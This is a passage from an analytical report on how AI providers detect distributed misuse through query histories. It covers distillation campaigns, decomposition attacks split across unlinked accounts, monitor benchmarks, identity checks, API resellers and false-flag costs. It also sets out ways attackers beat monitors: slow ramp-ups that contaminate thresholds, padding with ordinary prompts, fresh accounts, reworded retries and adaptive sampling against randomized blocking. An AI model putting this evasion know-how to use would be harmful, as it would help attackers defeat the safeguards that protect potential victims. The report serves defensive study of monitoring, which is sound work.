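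### The most coordinated ordinary users

Ordinary users also act in groups. A homework deadline sends many students to the same problems, and a company's scripts may send the same template from several accounts. Monitoring can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users, a limit that Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier. Khilar admits that this nearly restates what a threshold is, but it means a provider can measure the limit without having seen an attack.

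If a campaign matches ordinary behavior exactly, no monitor can do well. Suppose a group of ordinary users that behaves just like the campaign appears in a share π of ordinary weeks. A monitor will raise an alarm with the same probability q whether it sees that group or the campaign. False alarms caused by the ordinary group then occur in a share πq of weeks, which can't exceed the permitted false alarm rate α, so

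q ≤ α/π.

If a group of honest users whose queries are indistinguishable from the campaign's appears in one week in ten, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, no monitor can catch the campaign in more than 10% of the weeks it runs.

If the campaign differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, the provider can accumulate evidence over time. The best possible test takes about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where D (the relative entropy) measures how much a campaign changes the distribution of weekly scores. If the scores follow a bell curve and the campaign raises them by one standard deviation, D is 0.5 and the test takes about nine weeks at α = 1%. If the attacker halves the rise, D falls to 0.125 and the test takes about 37 weeks. The formula assumes that weekly scores are independent and that the campaign continues unchanged.

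Khilar also derived the campaign that is hardest to detect, which consists of real users' prompts with the useful ones slightly overrepresented. If a share p of ordinary queries are useful, an attacker sending n queries can add about √(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α)) useful ones without giving an ideal monitor enough evidence to flag the campaign. In WildChat, 1.48% of queries were about math, so over twelve weeks the 50 colluders could add only about 51 math prompts to the 290 or so that ordinary users would have sent. This calculation assumes that the accounts to watch have already been identified, so the attacker could probably add more against a real monitor.

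### What the monitor caught

Khilar developed the monitor on one set of weeks, then froze the design and tested it once on 17 later weeks. The later test is better evidence because Khilar had repeatedly changed the design after seeing the earlier results. The table shows how often three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in the later weeks. The third version scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

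| Traffic | Original monitor | Hollowed selection | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Math prompts only | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Half math, half ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Hardest campaign to detect | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Ten honest accounts running a math test | 87% | 100% | 97% |

Khilar repeated the test with another embedding model and with larger groups of accounts. Across these tests, the three versions caught plain campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, and hollowed selection caught padded campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks. On the earlier weeks, monitors that judged each account separately had caught at most 1% of campaigns.

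The monitor relies on campaigns having a narrow topic. On the earlier weeks, the original version caught 93% of math campaigns and 62% of programming campaigns, but only 1% of campaigns with a broad mix of instructions. A lab that wanted to copy many abilities at once might therefore go unnoticed.

Monitoring can also raise an alarm but miss most of the colluding accounts. In the earlier tests, at least 94% of the accounts the original version flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of all colluders.

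### What an undetected campaign gains

Evading the monitor helps an attacker only if the prompts are still useful for training the student model. Khilar therefore trained a small model on 3,000 prompts and answers from each kind of campaign, then tested it on 400 school math problems. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of them. The plain math campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points, and the half-padded one by 7.6. The campaign that was hardest to detect raised it by only 2.2.

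The best campaign that evaded every detector used math problems that another model had rewritten to sound like questions from real users. It raised the score by 4.4 points, 42% of the plain campaign's gain.

Real attackers may do better. The rewriting model was small and imitated users poorly, which left the equivalent of only 151 different prompts. A current model would probably write far more convincing prompts. The 4.4 points amount to only about 18 of the 400 problems, averaged over two training runs. A different student that already had much of the skill gained 9.8 points from just 100 math prompts, and padding did not measurably reduce that gain.

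Detection can also come too late. The monitor typically caught the plain campaign in its first week, but by then the student had gained 8.8 points, twice the gain from the best undetected campaign. Banning the accounts would stop further copying, but the attacker would keep the answers already collected.

### Where the monitor fails

An attacker can raise the monitor's threshold by starting slowly. When Khilar increased a campaign gradually over the eight weeks before the test, the detection rate fell from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection and from 89% to zero for the version that scores up to 20 groups. The threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so campaign weeks can set it once they make up more than 1% of the history. A single week is about 3% of a 31-week history.

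Keeping an old, uncontaminated reference raised the original monitor's detection of slow campaigns in the earlier weeks from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2%. Contamination can also harm honest users. When attack queries made up 5% of the reference traffic, the test by Liu and colleagues flagged 63% of honest batches.

Honest customers who evaluate a model can look exactly like attackers, because both send many problems on a topic most users rarely ask about. Ten accounts running a standard math test triggered hollowed selection every time, and three accounts triggered it 34% of the time. An operator would need other evidence, such as an identity check, before treating an alarm as proof of copying.

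Relays may be impossible to detect from queries alone. If relayed requests have the same pattern as ordinary ones, the α/π limit applies, with π close to one. But Khilar didn't simulate a relay, and a relay might be detectable if it mixes several people's conversations in one account. Anthropic discovered Moonshot's relay, but its defenses also use metadata to identify accounts that belong to reseller networks.

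The attacker's share of accounts may matter most on a large service. When colluders made up 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no version of the monitor that kept false alarms near 1% and still caught campaigns reliably. In simulated populations of up to 10,000 accounts, the colluders' score still exceeded the threshold, but the original monitor picked the wrong group. Scoring up to 20 groups caught at least 93% of plain campaigns, but only with a threshold chosen from the test data. The best threshold based on past data had a 5% false alarm rate.

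Linking some of the accounts would help with this problem. When Khilar revealed 30% of the colluders to the monitor, adding the accounts most similar to them found at least 96% of all colluders. This test also used thresholds chosen from the test data and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

Khilar proposes that a provider slow down a flagged group of accounts at randomly chosen times and check whether other accounts take over its work. In simulations, this test caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the flagged group. But it also gave a positive result for honest teams that share work between accounts in 82% to 98% of runs, and the test took twelve weeks.

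### How the test traffic differs from a provider's

WildChat contains consumer chats, but many distillation campaigns use developer APIs. Business customers may send many more templated requests through these APIs, which would make ordinary groups look more coordinated. IP addresses are also a poor substitute for accounts, because people can share an address or use several.

Coordination among accounts changed over time even within WildChat. Khilar measured the strongest pattern shared among accounts, then shuffled queries between accounts at random and measured the strongest pattern again. The ratio of the first to the second was 1.14 in the earlier weeks, barely above chance, and 2.22 in the later weeks. Nobody has published the same measurement for a commercial provider's traffic.

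The main tests also covered at most a few hundred accounts at a time, of which 14% to 50% were colluders. By comparison, 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. The simulated campaigns differed from the reported ones too. Each colluder sent only about 33 prompts a week, and in the plain version nearly all of them were about math. Alibaba's accounts reportedly sent far more. Moonshot's relay sent similarly few requests per account, but these included requests from real customers.

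## What limits remain when accounts cannot be linked?

If attackers can send each fragment of a task from a new, unlinked account and retry after each block, a service may be able to stop them only by refusing many honest people who make the same requests. Sun and colleagues proved this for an idealized defender that understands every request perfectly, and found that eight practical monitors did worse. The size of the problem depends on how many honest people want the same fragments and whether they keep recognizable accounts. The researchers had no real traffic to measure either factor.

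### Who sends a request and who gets the answer

A service can use accounts, timing, network data and anything else it records to group requests that seem to come from one sender. Sun and colleagues call such a group a "linkable group", and they call the person or team who ends up with a set of answers an "access coalition". Someone with three accounts that the service can't connect has three linkable groups but receives all the answers. A family that shares an account is a single linkable group, even if its members never discuss their answers.

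The harm depends on who ends up with the answers, but the service sees only the groups. To find out how much this alone limits a defense, the researchers gave their ideal defender the full history of requests from all accounts, unlimited computing power, and a perfect map from each request to the function it provides, where a function is one piece of working code that the attacker needs. The defender doesn't know what requests will come later or who will combine the answers.

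### Two worlds that look identical

Suppose a harmful program needs functions X, Y and Z, each of which honest programmers also need. Three new accounts ask for one function each. The accounts could all belong to an attacker, who assembles the program, or to three strangers with unrelated projects. The wording, timing and order of the requests are the same in either case.

The service receives the same input in both worlds, so any rule it uses will make the same decisions in both. This holds even for a rule that involves chance, if it draws the same random numbers. Allowing all three requests lets the attack succeed in one world, and blocking any of them refuses an honest programmer in the other.

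A better classifier can't distinguish the worlds, because it calculates its score from the same requests. Sun and colleagues prove this for anything the service could derive from the request history, including embeddings, draft answers, the model's internal activations and a monitor that retrains itself on the traffic. The proof doesn't cover outside evidence, such as an identity check or a record of where somebody ran the code.

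This argument rules out certainty, but the service may still make a good guess. If three unrelated users almost never request X, Y and Z on the same afternoon, seeing those requests together is evidence of an attack. How useful the guess is depends on how often honest users make the same requests.

### The cost of stopping a single attempt

The researchers first consider an attacker who sends each fragment once. They assume that the service can't tell which of several requests for the same function is the attacker's. If ten honest users and one attacker ask for function Y, each of the 11 requests is equally likely to be the attacker's, given everything the service can see. The lowest attack success rate that any defender can then achieve is

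ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D).

ASR is the highest attack success rate on any task. B is the average number of honest requests the defender blocks during one attack campaign. For each protected task, we count the honest requests for whichever required function receives the fewest. D is the sum of these counts over all protected tasks.

For example, suppose a task needs functions X and Y, and honest users send 30 requests for X and 10 for Y. Blocking every request for Y stops the attack while refusing the fewest honest requests, so D = 10, which is a quarter of the 40 honest requests.

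If the service refuses at most two honest requests on average, the attack succeeds 1 − 2/10 = 80% of the time. The service can achieve this rate by blocking every request for Y in a randomly chosen fifth of campaigns and none in the rest. If it refuses at most 1% of honest requests, B is 0.4 and the attack succeeds 96% of the time.

The proof that no defender can do better has three steps:

1. Let e be the chance that the defender blocks the attacker's request for a given function. The defender can't distinguish it from the c honest requests for that function, so it blocks each of those with the same chance. This costs c × e honest requests on average.
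2. The attack fails only if the defender blocks at least one of the attacker's requests. The chance of this is at most the sum of e over all the functions in the task.
3. Let d be the smallest c in the task. Stopping the task with probability 1 − ASR therefore costs at least d(1 − ASR) honest requests. Adding up all the tasks gives B ≥ D(1 − ASR).

A defender with several tasks to protect should make one random choice for all of them. Suppose it protects each of two tasks in a fifth of campaigns. An attacker who needs only one of the tasks succeeds 80% of the time if the defender protects both in the same campaigns, but 96% of the time if it chooses independently for each task.

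If no honest user ever asks for a function, blocking it doesn't make the service worse for honest users. An openly harmful request is close to this case, so the theorem places little limit on defenses against someone who keeps resending one to a randomized model, even from many accounts.

### Why returning users make defense cheaper

Sun and colleagues calculated how many honest requests a defense would have to block to stop every attack across 91 harmful programming tasks, using 11,393 honest requests for the same functions. When every honest request came through a new account, the defense had to block 1,998 of them, or 17.54%. When the honest requests for each function came from one stable account, it had to block only 0.80%.

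In the case that blocks fewer honest requests, the defender picks one function per task and blocks the first request for it from any account it hasn't seen before. The stable account loses one request per task, 91 in total, and can then continue freely. The attacker's new account also loses its first request, which is enough to stop an attacker who tries only once.

Real traffic probably falls between these extremes. The researchers also assigned honest requests to accounts at random in 800 ways and let the defender block 1% of them. The median attack success rate was 80%, and 90% of the results fell between 36% and 91%.

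Economists had already studied a similar problem in online communities. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) analyzed a game in which randomly paired players choose whether to cooperate, and anyone can cheat a partner and return under a new name. Trusting newcomers would be safe if names were permanent, but it rewards cheats when new names are free.

Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a good record. Blocking the first request from each new account is a mild form of this poor treatment. But attackers can build a good record too, for example by using an account for ordinary programming before the attack.

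### What retries change

An attacker who can retry can get past the rule against new accounts, because the account is no longer new by the second request.

Random blocking has a similar weakness if the service makes a new random choice for every request. The defended service is then itself a randomized model, and the attacker can get past the blocking by repeating requests. If the service blocks each of two fragments half the time, an attacker who tries each fragment once gets both answers 25% of the time. With five tries per fragment, each fragment gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, and the attacker gets both answers 94% of the time.

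The defender can prevent this by making the random choice once per function and reusing it for every later request, much like fixing the seed of a randomized classifier. But honest people retry too, so each one the service turns away now accounts for several blocked requests.

Let R be the maximum number of tries, and β the share of honest requests that the service blocks, counting retries. An honest user's job is one need for a function, however many requests it takes. Let d now be the smallest share of honest jobs that the service has to turn away to stop every attack. The lowest possible attack success rate is

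ASR = max(0, 1 − β/(d[R − (R − 1)β])).

With stable accounts, d is 0.80%, so blocking 1% of requests stops every attack when R = 1. At the same blocking rate, the attack succeeds 37% of the time with two tries and 92% with sixteen.

Much of this loss comes from how the formula counts costs. An honest user who gives up after 16 refusals counts as 16 blocked requests, so a cap on blocked requests forces the service to turn away far fewer people. Sun and colleagues also derive a version that counts only the share of honest jobs that never get an answer, f:

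ASR = max(0, 1 − f/d).

In the median random arrangement, d is about 5%, so a service willing to turn away 1% of honest jobs could hold the attack success rate at 80%, however many retries it allowed. If the service could instead block only 1% of requests, an attack with sixteen tries would succeed 99% of the time, but only 0.06% of honest jobs would go unanswered.

Counting jobs seems at least as reasonable as counting requests, since a user who gets an answer on the second try has lost little. The ideal defender's position is therefore less hopeless than the first formula suggests. However, the ideal defender recognizes every retry as a request for the same function, even when the attacker rewords it, which real monitors often fail to do.

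### Why feedback helps the attacker more

An attacker who sees which requests the service allows can try different wordings, languages, account ages and timings, and keep using what works. Suppose the best combination for function i gets through with probability rᵢ on each independent try. With R tries per function, the attacker's chance of getting every function can approach

V = ∏ [1 − (1 − rᵢ)^R],

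where the product runs over all the functions in the task. This chance approaches 100% as R grows unless at least one rᵢ is zero. To make it zero, the service has to block every honest request that looks the same.

The service records the same decisions the attacker sees but learns much less from them, because only the attacker knows which blocked requests belonged to the attack. As far as the service can tell, any blocked request might have come from an honest programmer.

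In 3,072 simulated settings, an attacker who always used the same approach had a median success rate of 47.2%. An attacker who used Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses an option more often as evidence grows that it is the best, reached 99.4%. Knowing the true probabilities in advance would have raised this only to 99.8%.

These simulations assume that the service is in the same state for every attempt, but a query history such as TwinGate's is meant to change that state. They therefore show that an attacker can quickly find the weaknesses of a defense that stays the same. A defense that reacts to failed attempts may be harder to learn.

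Learning also barely helped against the practical monitors, because sending each request from a new account already worked almost every time. It changed the success rate in only 4 of 720 comparisons, each time by less than one percentage point.

### Testing ten policies

Sun and colleagues started with 500 invented programming tasks, each with an unauthorized purpose. They used nine to develop the procedure and kept 262 of the other 491. For each of the 262, two commercial models refused the whole task, and an open model with its refusals removed couldn't complete it alone. The protected service answered every fragment of the task separately, and the combined answers passed automated tests.

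The main experiment used the 91 tasks for which every fragment had at least ten honest counterparts. Language models created these counterparts by rewriting each coding request for a harmless setting, and the researchers kept only the versions whose answers passed the same tests. They also rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by recognizing particular wording.

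The ten policies were no defense, a perfect map from requests to functions, and eight practical monitors. Some of the monitors were adapted versions of Sun and colleagues' earlier TwinGate design and of the clustering monitor from *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Others followed the sequential monitor by Yueh-Han and colleagues and the ledger by Yang and colleagues.

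Each policy was supposed to block at most 1% of the matched honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The researchers set the thresholds on separate tasks, so some policies exceeded the 1% limit in the test. These are the results when the attacker had one try:

| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matched honest requests blocked | Attack success, new kinds of task | Matched honest requests blocked |
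|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian (single requests) | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sequential monitor | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Ledger | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
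| Function matcher | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect map, service-wide memory | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy that stayed within both limits let more than 97% of attacks succeed. The perfect map stopped every attack by recording which functions the service had given to anyone and blocking any request that would complete a task. It also blocked over 22% of matched honest requests because it treated all users as one person. When the same map kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no requests and so stopped no attacks, because every new account started with an empty record.

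Some of that blocking happens because the defender has to decide immediately. A defender who knew what would come later could have stopped every attack by blocking 17% of the same requests.

A retry had the largest effect on the function matcher, which compares each request with stored examples of the 365 functions. In a separate check of whether the benchmark could register a successful defense, the matcher stopped every attack on the first try. The average attack success rate rose to 98.9% with one retry and 100% with five tries in total. The stored examples included the attacker's original requests, and the retries were reworded variants, so the matcher probably stopped the first tries by matching their wording.

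Monitors did better when few honest users wanted the same functions as attackers. On the new kinds of task, with one matched honest request for each attack request, the sequential monitor held attack success to 40% while staying within both limits, but success rose to 84% with five tries. With about 12 honest requests for each attack request, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first try and all of them on the second.

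### How fair the retests were

The retests are weak evidence about how well the original monitors would work. All the language-model judges used the same small two-billion-parameter model and received only the first 400 characters of each request. The typical matched honest request was over 6,000 characters long and opened with background about the harmless setting. In 2,488 of 2,491 test cases, the excerpt ended before the coding request began.

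TwinGate's encoders read only 64 tokens, less than 5% of a typical request. With 512 tokens, TwinGate recognized the relevant functions better, but it still had no threshold that caught attacks within both limits. Several of the original monitors could also read answers or tool activity, which this experiment left out.

The rotation of roles also nearly guarantees one of the main findings, that the monitors typically blocked the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as the matched honest ones across 1,381 threshold settings on the new kinds of task. The researchers assigned the attacker's role without regard to the text, so a monitor could hardly have done much better by reading it.

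Comparing the original attack fragments with the honest versions provides better evidence. At first, several monitors separated the two almost perfectly because all the honest versions began with the same 162 characters. After the researchers removed the added background, the monitors did little better than chance. This suggests the fragments look like honest requests, at least when language models write both.

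The perfect map's results depend on the researchers' constructed counts of honest requests for each function, not on how well a monitor reads requests. If all the functions in a task are equally popular, blocking one rejects half of the matched honest requests for a two-part task but only a fifth for a five-part task. Stopping several tasks together also rejects fewer honest requests when they share functions, because blocking one function can stop more than one task.

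In one of the simulated traffic mixes, matched requests made up 0.061% of honest traffic. Blocking a quarter of them would mean refusing about 155 of every million honest requests, which an operator might accept. But nearly all of those refusals would affect people who need these particular functions, such as programmers writing security tools, so the matched group has its own limit.

### How hidden and how cheap new accounts are

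The limits are less severe if the service can link some accounts. In *The Chatbot Knows It's You*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which chatbot conversations came from the same person when users had not logged in. Their system compared writing style, timing, content and signs of personality. It gave two conversations by the same person on different topics a higher match score than conversations by two different people 92% of the time.

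The method would probably struggle with fragments. Wang and colleagues excluded conversations of fewer than four turns because these contained almost no useful signal. They also found that technical questions were among the hardest to match. A fragment can be a single technical request, and the attacker can have a language model write it.

Timing can reveal larger operations. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, looked for accounts controlled by the same software. If a program has eight workers sharing 40 accounts, and each worker waits for an answer before sending another request, at most eight accounts are busy at once. The accounts therefore take turns, which lowers this ratio:

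variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for the individual accounts.

The ratio is about 1 for unrelated accounts. If two accounts alternate perfectly, the total never changes and the ratio is 0.

Once the service knew a fifth of a campaign's accounts, timing could identify most of the rest within 20 minutes for several kinds of software (an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00). Attackers can avoid this by giving each worker its own account, although doing so reduced their throughput to between 55% and 61% when account quotas were tight and they could run few requests at once. A company that spreads its work over several accounts leaves the same pattern as an attacker, while a decomposition attack of three or four requests is too short to leave a pattern.

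New accounts cost attackers a small amount of money. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, passing a platform's phone check cost an average of $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, attacks made with no defense in place used about 3.5 requests each. At these prices, sending each request from a new account would cost about $0.90 per attack in the US and $17 in Japan.

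These prices matter more to someone who repeatedly queries a randomized model. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 1% chance of success per try and lost an account after every failure, so the attack needed 100 accounts on average, which would cost $26 or $493. Neither sum would stop a determined attacker, but also requiring a payment card or an identity check could raise the price considerably.

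### Changes that restore a defense

If the service knew who received each answer, it could allow every fragment of an attack except the last. Sun and colleagues calculate that this would stop every attack without refusing any honest user. Reliable account linkage brings a service closer to this ideal.

Friedman and Resnick propose that a trusted issuer give each person a single anonymous identifier for each community, with no replacements. A service could then keep one history per person without knowing anyone's real name, and someone banned for an attack couldn't return as a newcomer. Several people working together would still have separate histories. Friedman and Resnick also consider entry fees, which discourage people from discarding identities but exclude some honest newcomers.

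Other anonymous systems limit how much each person can send. *STAR* (2026) describes a way to cap each user's requests, including those to AI services, without linking them. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes giving each person a limited number of anonymous tokens for each website and period. It also restates Douceur's result that, without a central authority, attacks using many identities are always possible.

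A cap on requests could make hundreds of retries impractical, but it wouldn't stop a decomposition attack that needs only three or four answers. A cap low enough to stop that attack would make the service useless to honest customers. The tokens in *Clear Human Web* also don't give the website a lasting pseudonym for each user, so it couldn't build up a history of the fragments one person submits.

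The service can also control how people use its answers. For example, it could run code in its own restricted environment and return only the results, which would give an attacker fewer working pieces to combine. Honest programmers who need the code itself would not get it unless the service released it to people with verified permission.

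## How do providers use query histories, and what does it cost users?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they look for misuse that is visible only across several requests. Anthropic stores recent conversations for this purpose and bans the accounts it can link to an attacker. There is little independent measurement of how well this works, and honest users bear much of the burden. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, a monitor that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users will flag about 110 honest users for each attacker it catches.

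### What the companies say they do

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers for its most capable models to be stored for 30 days. The rule mainly affected business customers whose conversations it had not stored before. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking, the many-variants attack that Hughes and colleagues tested, as one reason. It also mentions espionage and data extortion, which Anthropic's classifiers can detect only by examining many requests together. So at least one large provider keeps a query history partly to catch repeated queries to a randomized model.

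The 30-day limit shouldn't help a best-of-N attacker much. An attacker who could send ten variants a month without attracting attention would need more than four years to send 500. But an attacker with four fragments could send one every 31 days and finish in about three months, and the record would never contain two of them unless the first had already raised a flag.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days, except those that were flagged or that it is legally required to keep.

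In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic says it banned every account it could link to the people behind four weapons projects. These people had split their work over many sessions to hide its purpose. One group, in Yemen, used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the group, it had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

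Bans for hacking are more common. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards or Anthropic's investigators had identified the accounts.

The threat report also describes a real attacker who tried many variants. During a campaign to copy Claude, a lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Most failed, and the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

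OpenAI gives a similar reason for looking beyond single requests. It says the risks from more capable models often emerge over time, not in one prompt and its answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Google says it recognized one large copying campaign in real time.

Providers also share what they find, because attackers often use several of them. A studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps used Claude for its artificial personas and other providers' models for suggested replies and pictures. Each provider's records would have contained only one part of the operation, and Anthropic passed its findings to the others.

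### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

The attackers built a system that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defenses. Their system tracked the attack's progress and combined results from different sessions, so Claude carried out the tasks without seeing their larger purpose.

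Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per intrusion campaign. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, a pace that human hackers couldn't match. (Anthropic had first published a figure of thousands per second, and corrected it the next day.)

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days working out the full extent of the operation, banning accounts as they identified them. In its published account, Anthropic doesn't explain which signals led to the detection or how the investigators connected the sessions.

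The case is good evidence that a provider can detect a long attack even if its individual requests look harmless. It is much weaker evidence about attacks with low request rates, because several requests per second is unusual enough to notice without understanding any of them. Anthropic also detected the attack too late to prevent the successful intrusions. Afterward, it began developing earlier warning systems and new techniques for investigating attacks spread over many accounts.

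### What outsiders have measured

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack on leading safeguards that needed hundreds of thousands of queries and drew many flags. The researchers therefore call for providers to monitor queries in batches. They expect that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned, but their test accounts were exempt from bans, so the study does not show how soon a provider would act.

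Most other public evidence about these monitoring systems comes from the companies, which choose the cases they publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and aren't typical of misuse. Readers can't tell from lists of caught attackers and counts of banned accounts how many attackers escaped or how many bans were mistakes.

### The case for identity checks and higher prices

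A weak monitor can be enough if an attacker needs many requests and can't return after a ban. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* made this argument when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were the leading models. Its main example is a group that wants help with a biological weapon and needs at least hundreds of answers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposes that the provider remove sensitive biology from its ordinary model and offer it through a separate service with these controls:

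1. Customers prove who they are, for example with a passport, which makes it hard to open a second account.
2. The service costs perhaps five times as much as the ordinary one, so people use it only when they need it. The extra revenue pays for the other controls.
3. Several automated monitors score each request and answer, sometimes with knowledge of the customer's earlier requests.
4. Experts read the most suspicious requests, perhaps one in 1,000.
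5. If the experts find an attempt at bioterrorism, the provider bans the customer permanently and informs the police. An attempted jailbreak also leads to a permanent ban.

Suppose the monitors catch each harmful request only 5% of the time. The chance of at least one catch in 100 requests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Repetition helps the defender here by the same formula that makes it help an attacker who keeps querying a randomized model.

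The argument depends heavily on the number of requests, since the chance of catching an attacker falls from 64% with 20 requests to 14% with three. Redwood Research acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough for some attackers, though it doubts that they would help much. The programming attacks that Sun and colleagues tested needed only about 3.5 requests each, so such monitoring would miss most of them. The calculation also assumes that the chance of catching each request is independent of the others, but an attacker whose disguise works once may be able to use it 100 times.

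The chance that at least one attacker succeeds rises with the number of attackers. If 200 groups each have a 0.6% chance of finishing undetected, the chance that at least one does is about 70%. To address this, Redwood Research suggests requiring the provider to either make its monitoring much more reliable or close the service if more than three police investigations are open at once.

Harm from cybercrime depends more on volume, so a provider can tolerate some missed requests. Redwood Research estimates that the damage might stay below $100 million if no more than 100,000 harmful requests get through. But a provider can't easily move hacking ability to a separate service, because any good programming model has some of it. Identity checks would then apply to everyone who uses the main model.

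Higher prices probably do little to stop attackers directly. If a try costs one cent, 100 tries cost $1, or $5 at five times the price. The identity check matters more because it can make each ban permanent.

Providers have adopted parts of this plan. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to verify their identity to reach certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. They need a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. Organizations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI asks some users for a government ID too, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions.

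Neither company says that every account must pass these checks. An attacker who can carry out the attack from an unverified account never has to face them.

### Resold access

An identity check at best identifies the person who opened the account, but resellers open accounts and pass other people's requests through them. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Its officials attributed the attackers' speed and low costs partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

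These defenses can't protect an open model that an attacker runs on their own hardware, because no provider is there to keep a query history. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that the safeguards of older open models are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, attackers can start a new session and try again, which is the simplest form of repeated-query attack and has worked well enough for many of them.

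Resellers cause a different problem because they mix several people's requests in one history. Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on poxviruses. A monitor that judged the account as a whole would have had to find that hour among everyone else's work, and could easily have wrongly linked requests from different customers.

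Stolen access makes the records even more misleading. In another case, an attacker used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Those requests would count against the company's account, and a ban would punish the victim of the theft. Higher prices wouldn't discourage thieves either, because they don't pay the bill.

Resellers can also return quickly after a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life-science researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform had used a service that stored no conversations, which hid their content. Its developers also set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

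A provider's query history, however, is only one of several places to catch an AI-assisted hacker. The British officials note that hacking at this speed creates a lot of noise on the victim's network, and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly all the attacks they have seen.

### How many innocent users a monitor flags

Most users of a large service are honest, so even a small false positive rate can produce many more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers. A monitor that flags 90% of attackers and 1% of honest users will flag 90 attackers and 9,999 honest users, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct.

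The table shows how this ratio changes with other made-up figures:

| Attackers among users | Attackers caught | Honest users flagged | Innocent users flagged per attacker caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 111 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1% | 1,111 |

Catching more attackers barely improves the ratio. Reducing false positives improves it in direct proportion. Monitoring a group with more attackers in it does too, which is a reason to concentrate checks on a few risky capabilities.

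Human review can remove many of the mistakes. If reviewers clear 95% of the flagged honest users and confirm 90% of the flagged attackers, about six honest users remain flagged for each confirmed attacker. But reviewers have to examine 10,089 accounts, which takes about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each, and they read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 honest users.

A provider can also wait for a second flag before it bans anyone. If the two flags were independent, only about 100 honest users would receive both, compared with 81 attackers. In practice, the same people tend to be flagged again because their work looks suspicious every time. If half of the honest users flagged once are security testers or virologists who always trigger the monitor, about 5,000 honest users still receive a second flag, or about 62 for each attacker flagged twice. Waiting also gives an attacker extra tries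 at a randomized model.

False flags also affect more users over time. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest users each month, and its mistakes are independent from month to month, about 11% of honest users will be flagged at least once in a year. The harm depends on what follows a flag, since a refused request is a nuisance but a ban can stop a business from operating.

### Customers who don't want their data stored

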